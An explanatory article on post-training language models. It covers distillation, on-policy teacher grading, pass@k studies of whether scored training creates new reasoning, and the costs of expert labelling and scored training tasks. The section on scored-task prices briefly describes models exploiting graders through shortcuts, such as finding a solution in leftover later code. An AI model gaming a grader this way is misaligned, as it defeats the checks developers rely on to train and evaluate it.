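Developers use the simpler method to protect existing abilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that taught a reasoning model to also answer without long reasoning. For the reasoning half of the data, the team used the model's own filtered responses so that the fine-tuning would not damage its reasoning. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell only from 83.8% to 81.9%.

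### Copying a stronger model

A small model can learn from scores directly, or it can imitate a larger model that has already done so, which is a form of distillation. DeepSeek tried both methods on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with scores for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. It gave another copy no scored training, only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples it had produced with its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

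| Test | Direct scored training | Copying DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

A much smaller set of demonstrations can be enough. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), 920 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the same base model from 16.8% to 61.2% on AIME 2024. DAPO-32B, the best of three models trained directly with scores, reached 50.6% after training on 17,000 problems.

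But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite order, with DAPO averaging 93.6% on three easier mathematics tests and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaging 91.4%. Scored training also does better in the paper for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The most likely reason for the disagreement at 32 billion is the choice of tests, since both models score close to the maximum on the easier ones. Copying has a large advantage only on hard problems, which a model rarely solves by itself and so rarely gets a reward for.

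None of these comparisons includes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through scored training. They are good evidence that copying solutions takes less compute than finding them again, but they do not show that demonstrations could have replaced the scores in DeepSeek-R1's own training. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still take larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

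### Grading every token

A copied solution has the weakness of any demonstration, in that the student never sees how to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student make the attempts and the teacher grade them:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher goes through the attempt and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token after the same preceding text.
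3. The token's grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student trains with a policy gradient, in which each token's own grade replaces the score for the whole attempt.

If $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the grade of token $y_t$, written as a single logarithm, is

$$g_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

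Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that point, this is minus the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The training therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The student in the earlier example works out 5 + 2 × 3 from left to right. If it starts with "5 + 2" with probability 0.9, and the teacher would do so with probability 0.02, the grade for that start is $\log(0.02/0.9) \approx -3.8$. Several tokens later, the student writes "21" after "7 × 3 =". If the teacher would write "21" at that point with probability 0.97 and the student with probability 0.98, the grade is −0.01. Almost the whole penalty falls on the decision to add first, whereas a pass-or-fail check wouldn't show which step was wrong.

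Thinking Machines found this pattern in a student model's attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the preceding text.

The method takes little compute because the small student does all the writing and the teacher only processes the resulting text once. Training can also save compute by using unfinished attempts, since the grades don't depend on the ending. The student can't earn good grades by fooling a checker, but it will learn the teacher's mistakes.

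The teacher can only grade what the student writes, so grading can't reward a useful step that the student never produces. Developers therefore usually start with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions, which can get the student to produce such steps at least occasionally, and then use grading to make it produce them reliably.

### A tenth of the GPU hours

The Qwen team compared teacher grading with scored training from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's solutions. Both runs used only mathematics and code.

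| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
| Scored training | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the difference of 6.8 points on the 2024 test is about two problems. But distillation scored higher on all six tests in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, including one of general knowledge.

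Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of this comparison, but not the scored run. They first fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B on teacher solutions to 400,000 problems, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the fine-tuning results, they estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million problems to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the computation that further fine-tuning would have needed if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Both figures assume that the fine-tuning trend continues well beyond the data.

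The saving also depends on having a stronger teacher. The 1,800 GPU hours do not include training one, and Qwen's largest model, which served as one of the teachers, had gone through scored training itself. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, distillation would reduce total computation only if training the teacher took less than the roughly 16,000 GPU hours saved on the student. Qwen distilled six smaller models from two large ones that it wanted anyway, so the teachers required no extra training. A laboratory training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it cannot save computation this way.

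The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student, though. For the actual run, Thinking Machines used the finished Qwen3-8B to grade the base version of the same model, because it was a slightly better teacher than the 32-billion-parameter model.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher with higher test scores can be useless or even harmful. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested two teachers on one student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first teacher was a copy of the student given further scored training. The second, which scored slightly higher, was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same distillation. The student closed more than 80% of its gap with the first teacher but did not improve at all under the second.

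The researchers then used the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through scored training as the student. When its own earlier version graded it, the student lost everything it had gained from that training. The result was almost exactly the same when the 7-billion-parameter model graded it, although that model scored higher than the student. Evidently the two teachers gave nearly the same grades because they had learned from the same data, and those grades returned the student to its old way of reasoning.

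Li and colleagues conclude that teacher grading works only if the teacher knows something the student has not already had in its training and the two reason in similar enough ways. To test the second condition, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model separately with two teachers that had similar scores. The teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's produced the better student, and the gap remained even after the overlaps became equal. When teacher and student reasoned too differently, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before grading began clearly improved the result.

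Grades also get less reliable as an attempt gets longer, because the teacher has to judge continuations of text it would never have written. In one test, the teacher took over from the student partway through an attempt. Its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best when attempts stopped at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability began at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. This is a serious limitation for software and research tasks, where attempts can be far longer.

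### A teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student rather than a stronger model. The student gets only the problem, while the copy also gets the solution and grades the student's attempt. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested this method on five models that reason at length before answering. After training, all five scored lower on average across three mathematics competitions. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the least affected lost 0.8 points.

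The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed almost 39,000, so the short training limit might have caused the poor results. To check, the researchers kept the same limit and trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, without showing it the solutions. The student's score rose to 39.2%. When they showed the larger teacher the solutions, the student finished at 35.0%, below its score before training.

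The likely cause is that a model with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to hesitate. The ordinary teacher gave good grades to words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come before a correction, but the teacher with the solution gave them bad grades. The trained students then used fewer of them. They scored as well as before or better when the test limited them to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but worse when they had enough tokens to check their work. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm. Two models without long reasoning improved slightly on a number puzzle.

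As with any teacher that has information the learner lacks, the student can copy the teacher's confidence but not the knowledge that justified it.

### Scores to discover, grades to pass on

Sang and colleagues propose combining scores with teacher grading, because grading needs a teacher with something new to teach and training on scores can produce one. A large model first trains on scores. A small model then copies the large model's solutions, and finally the large model grades the small model's attempts. They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student, Qwen3-8B as the teacher and one fixed set of checked mathematics problems.

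| Training of the small model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, no teacher | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Full sequence | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Teacher without scored training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| No copying before grading | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Copying but no grading | 76.0% | 22.4% |

The most important result is in the third row, where a larger teacher that had not trained on these scores produced a worse student than direct scored training did. This fits the finding that size alone doesn't make a good teacher. The ranking was the same with Llama models, where the teacher that had not trained on the scores was about nine times the student's size. On two programming tests, the full sequence beat direct scored training by 3.3 and 3.8 points.

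Training on scores helped the small model again once it had learned from the teacher. In a version of the experiment that held back half of the problems, scored training on that half raised the model from 75.4% to 78.5% on MATH-500. The same number of extra updates on problems it had already seen raised it only to 75.7%.

These comparisons hold the number of checked problems constant, but not the computation. Scored training takes more computation per attempt for a teacher with 8 billion parameters than for a student with 1.7 billion. The results therefore favour the sequence when checked problems are scarce, but they don't show which method is better when computation is scarce.

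A student may also be able to outperform its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had already had some scored training. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and it never caught up with the teacher. With the paper's variant, it beat the teacher's score of 64.5%.

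## Experiments on whether scored training finds new solutions

If scored training raises a model's accuracy on single attempts from 40% to 70%, that doesn't show whether training created a new capability or only drew out one the base model already had. To find out, researchers let both the base model and the trained model try each problem many times.

### Many attempts at each problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. At $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

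Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves each of them 2% of the time. The trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Anyone who needs an answer on the first try should use the trained model, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

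Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct attempt out of four and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The simpler formula with $p = 1/4$ gives 44%, and its estimates are too low on average.

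### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after scored training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions had learned from pass-or-fail scores without any demonstrations. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

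Yue and colleagues also followed a training run of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held back for testing.

| Training steps | Accuracy on training problems | pass@256 on training problems | Accuracy on test problems | pass@256 on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
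| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the test problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, pass@256 rose by a point and then fell.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current scored training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

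They had a further argument from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

For two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexity, so Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model could already have produced them. This is weak evidence because perplexity is an average over tokens. A solution of 3,000 tokens might have ten decisive ones, each of which the base model would write only once in 1,000 times. Their low probability raises the perplexity by only 2.3% compared with a case where all ten were certain, but it makes the whole solution $10^{30}$ times less likely.

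### Guesses, budgets and familiar problems

With many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 guesses include it 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

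The result also depends on how many attempts are allowed, since a model with unlimited attempts would solve almost any problem. Yue and colleagues reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical to run. That is fair with respect to computation, but one right answer among 1,024 is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A patient with a medical question can't pick it out the way a programmer with good tests can. A high pass@1024 therefore matters more to a developer, who can train on the rare successes, than to most users.

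Contamination can also bias the comparison. If a benchmark's solutions were in the pretraining text, the base model may reproduce them from memory given enough attempts, which leaves the trained model little to discover. Removing the test problems from the later training data doesn't fix this. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an invented task to avoid this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They also argue that base models catch up only on tasks where they already do well with many attempts. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts each before any scored training, so new discoveries could have added at most 4 points.

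### Combining known skills

In the invented task, a model predicts what a function does to a string of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might write it twice, so applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba". Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the single functions by next-token prediction, then trained it with scores on combinations of two. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the single steps. Neither next-token training on the same data nor scored training on single functions produced these results.

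Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so that 7 might be written "e10". Scored training greatly improved the model on problems in three to five linked parts when the demonstrations had included two-part problems. Without those demonstrations, it brought no improvement on the longer problems, although the model had the separate skills. The results may differ because Yuan's model practised on the simplest combinations during scored training, while the Qwen model started with three-part problems, where it may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

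Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether scored training leads a model to invent a method. Some of their problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The demonstrations showed one method or both, on problems of two to five steps. The table gives accuracy on longer problems, of six to nine steps.

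| Methods in the demonstrations | Before scored training | After scored training |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

A model that had seen both methods learned which to use for which problem. The model that had seen only the forward method still failed on 89% of the problems that ask for the starting number. Scored training did improve a known method, raising the accuracy of the model that worked backwards from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit that method.

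Other experiments also indicate that the training problems must themselves require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored over 69% on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them, and they stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

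The structure of a solution also affects how easily models learn it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After scored training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used forms of expression they had not practised. They mastered balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ before deeply nested ones, and remained weakest on those nested to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

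### Longer training

Scored training may also need more time than most experiments give it. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged training can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who saw no new strategies in their own runs, accept that new abilities seem to emerge from continued training on challenging problems.

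The clearest evidence comes from a small model whose entire pretraining was known. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained it to rewrite strings one rule at a time. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In scored training, the model had to reduce a long string to the right single letter. Its limit of 256 tokens was too short to write out every step on harder problems.

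The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After scored training, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared in its pretraining data, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check these shortcuts, and most were valid. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in fewer steps.

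The shortcuts are again new combinations of steps that the model already knew. Shortcuts that merge successive steps only began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and they became more common than single steps at about 12,500. Yue's run lasted 450 iterations. The models and tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly, but a short run could easily end before anything new appears.

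Training only on the model's own successes improved faster at first and then stalled. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. GRPO gives each success a weight of +1 and each failure −1, so the shortcut gets a total weight of −1 and becomes rarer. Training on successes alone ignores the failures and reinforces the shortcut in the two successes.

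### Teacher solutions at the edge of a model's ability

A score is no help with a problem on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get past this, in three rounds:

1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, which shows how hard the problem is for it.
2. It trains on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for problems it solved rarely or never.
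3. It trains on scores, using problems from a range of difficulty that suits its current ability.

The experiments tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary scored training lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it, so luck explains some of these gains. But luck alone should produce about as many losses, where only the base model solved the problem, and there were only 38.

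The improvement can't all be attributed to the scores, because each model was also trained on between 60 and 103 teacher solutions in total, and the experiment didn't include a model trained only on those solutions. In the distillation experiments described earlier, 920 solutions were enough to greatly change a larger model.

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), the base version of that model solved 68% of 120 AIME problems with the same number of attempts. The tests differ, but part of the curriculum's gain may come from learning to put answers in the required format or finish them in time.

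### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues looked for the places in a response where scored training makes a difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. Its accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The base model then wrote the solutions with occasional help from the trained one. At each position, both models read the text so far. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the base model chose a token as usual. If they disagreed, the trained model supplied its most likely token instead. The trained model stepped in at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average response, and these substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain.

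| How the response was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, accounts for about a third of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write it by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the word's position evidently matters. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

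Favouring responses that were already likely doesn't explain all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that makes a response twice as likely as another 16 times as likely instead. This helped a little on MATH-500 but didn't consistently help on AIME, where more responses ended in repetition or without an answer.

With many attempts, the combination of the two models solved more problems than the trained model.

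| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The lead of 6.1 points over the trained model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The interval for the lead over the base model just includes zero. Taking each whole response from one model or the other, in proportions that gave the same accuracy, reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts, so the models have to be combined within each response.

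The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the combination uses about twice as much computation per attempt as the trained model because it runs both models for every token. With the computation needed for 256 attempts by the trained model, the combination could make about 128, which solve 61.0%, so it no longer has an advantage. The largest model in the study, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern at 256 attempts per method, with 72.5% for the combination, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model.

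### Lost variety and missing discoveries

A pass@k curve shows only the net effect of gains and losses. If the two-problem test included a third problem, C, that the base model never solves and the trained model solves 90% of the time, both models would solve about two thirds of the problems at 256 attempts. The curves would meet there even though training had found a way to solve C.

Listing the problems each model solved avoids this difficulty. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, and failed four that the base model had solved. For these models, the lists support the claim that training produced very few new solutions.

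The losses probably come from reduced variety. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. Updates from other problems change the same weights, so the rare solution can be lost. Responses do become more alike after training. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang's base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model produced 3.2. With the borrowed tokens, the average was 9.7.

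Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Given many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. A higher temperature varies the wording at every step, which may not bring back an approach that the model has stopped using.

The borrowing experiment shows that the trained model's choices can help while avoiding most of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these choices lead to solutions the base model could never produce, or that lost variety explains the whole difference at 256 attempts.

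### From small models to frontier systems

These experiments need access to the base model, control over the training and hundreds of attempts per problem, so nearly all of them use small open models. The training is also short. Yue's run had 450 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 128 problems. That makes about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. Krishnamurthy's scored runs took two or three hours on at most four GPUs.

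Evidence that scored training can find new solutions applies to larger systems better than evidence that it can't. If a small model can turn known steps into a procedure it almost never used before, there is no obvious reason why a large one couldn't. A failure to find anything new in 450 training steps is weak evidence about a run many times as long in which the model can use tools and respond to feedback. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and name larger scale, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways forward. They also point out that programs that discovered new moves in Go are a poor guide to language models, because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, and because the pretraining that makes the search feasible also keeps it close to what the model already does.

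The effect of model size is hard to predict. A larger base model has learned more steps that training could combine, but it can also solve more problems within 1,000 attempts, which leaves fewer new solutions for training to find. Outsiders usually can't test this on the strongest systems because the developers don't release the base models. Even for developers, the test would be expensive on long tasks. If one attempt at a research problem takes a million tokens, measuring pass@1024 takes about a billion tokens per problem for each model.

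## Spending records: what labels, judgements and scored tasks cost

The experiments on language models mostly held the number of problems or the amount of computation constant, and they rarely included what it cost to have people write the problems. Developers have to pay for both the computation and the problems. Enough prices are now public for a rough comparison, although many come from companies that sell training data.

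### Records that somebody else paid for

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from data that cost DeepMind almost nothing. Its 2020 version trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. To add a structure, a laboratory often has to purify the protein, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays. The archive's American operator estimates that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing all 170,000 would cost around $17 billion. A training run took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent.

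Public funders paid for much of this work to support biology and drug design, not machine learning. AlphaFold might also have worked with fewer structures. But in a field without such an archive, a developer who wants records of this quality has to pay for them.

Language models benefit from unpaid work on a larger scale. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write, from scratch, the training text for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For example, at 1,000 words an hour and $5 an hour, a trillion words would cost $5 billion.

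Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should pay the people who wrote their training text. Their estimate is a replacement cost, though, and a market price would probably be much lower, because the writers have already written the text for their own reasons and any number of models can train on it. There may be no text to collect for work that people seldom write down, such as how an accountant tracks down an error in a client's books, in which case developers have to hire an accountant.

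### What an hour of judgement costs

In Christiano's experiments, people paid roughly the minimum wage compared video clips, taking a few seconds for each comparison. Developers still hire generalists for simple ratings, and the careers site Built In lists their pay at about $15 to $20 an hour. Judging professional work costs far more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from October, recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers.

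Those rates are the kind that make headlines, but *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers advertised pay more broadly. On 4 December 2026 it included 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The table shows the median rate at the best-paying and worst-paying platform in each field.

| Field | Best-paying platform | Worst-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
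| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some of the gap arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. A contractor may also earn little despite a high advertised rate, if they get only a few hours of work.

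The work itself has become slower. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a listing at $90 to $150 an hour for financial advisers, who would check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's tolerance for risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer who joined several hundred others on a project. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterwards. This produces a demonstration and a rubric together, so the same hours of work can support both imitation and scored training. (The client cancelled the project within days of the writer's arrival.)

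AI developers who hire experts through a recruiter pay more than the experts receive. Mercor, one such recruiter, passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that rate, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the developer about $150.

### One data company's revenue

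The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on Mercor's financial documents. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that money came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products.

Larger published figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, said its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), which is about $167 million for the month. The research firm Sacra estimates that the annualised figure reached $3 billion by the end of October. Valuations are a worse guide to spending. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, and The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got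 a $1 Billion Valuation* is about a company with $30 million in orders.

Sacra also cites earlier disclosures that Mercor's experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. If that rate still held in early 2026, two thirds of $614 million would have paid for at most about 4.8 million hours of work in six months, whereas the backflip experiment needed less than one hour.

Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those hours went to each kind of signal. Mercor's experts rate answers, write tasks and write the checks that score them. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds copies of office software in which AI agents can practise. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody's argument that models can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score, so the shortage is now in places to practise. Foody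 was announcing an investment in such places, so he had a reason to say this, but the purchase itself is evidence that a seller of human judgement expects demand for scored tasks.

### The price of a scored task

For a 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments. Several agreed that a task (an instruction and a grader to score the result) usually costs $200 to $2,000. Very complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000.

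The environment can cost extra. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, each task often has its own environment, which is fairly cheap to set up. A developer that wants to be the only customer pays a price four to five times higher.

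At $150 an hour, $1,000 pays for less than seven hours of expert time. Writing the instruction may take only a small part of that. The model is trained to get high scores, so the grader must not reward shortcuts, and one founder told Barber and Denain that ensuring this takes many rounds of checking. In a programming task, for example, the model may find the solution in a later version of the code that the task's author forgot to remove.

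A task's difficulty also has to suit the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another person has to solve it without seeing the answer. At a success rate of around 70%, a developer might discard the task for harder ones. Developers therefore need new tasks as the model improves.

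Some sellers save money by having a language model write the replica website. One researcher complained that the result is often buggy and useless for training. Experts are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to manage thousands of them, check their work and make sure they don't get a chatbot to do it. Several interviewees considered this the main limit on growth.

### $2,400 of computation per task

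Running a task through training costs money too. The best-known estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that one attempt takes 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's model Grok 4 at the time. That makes $7.50 per attempt. Each training run makes 64 attempts at the task, and the developer uses the task in five runs:

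$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

They argued that saving money on a $100 task makes little sense if a developer will spend $2,400 on training with it, and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

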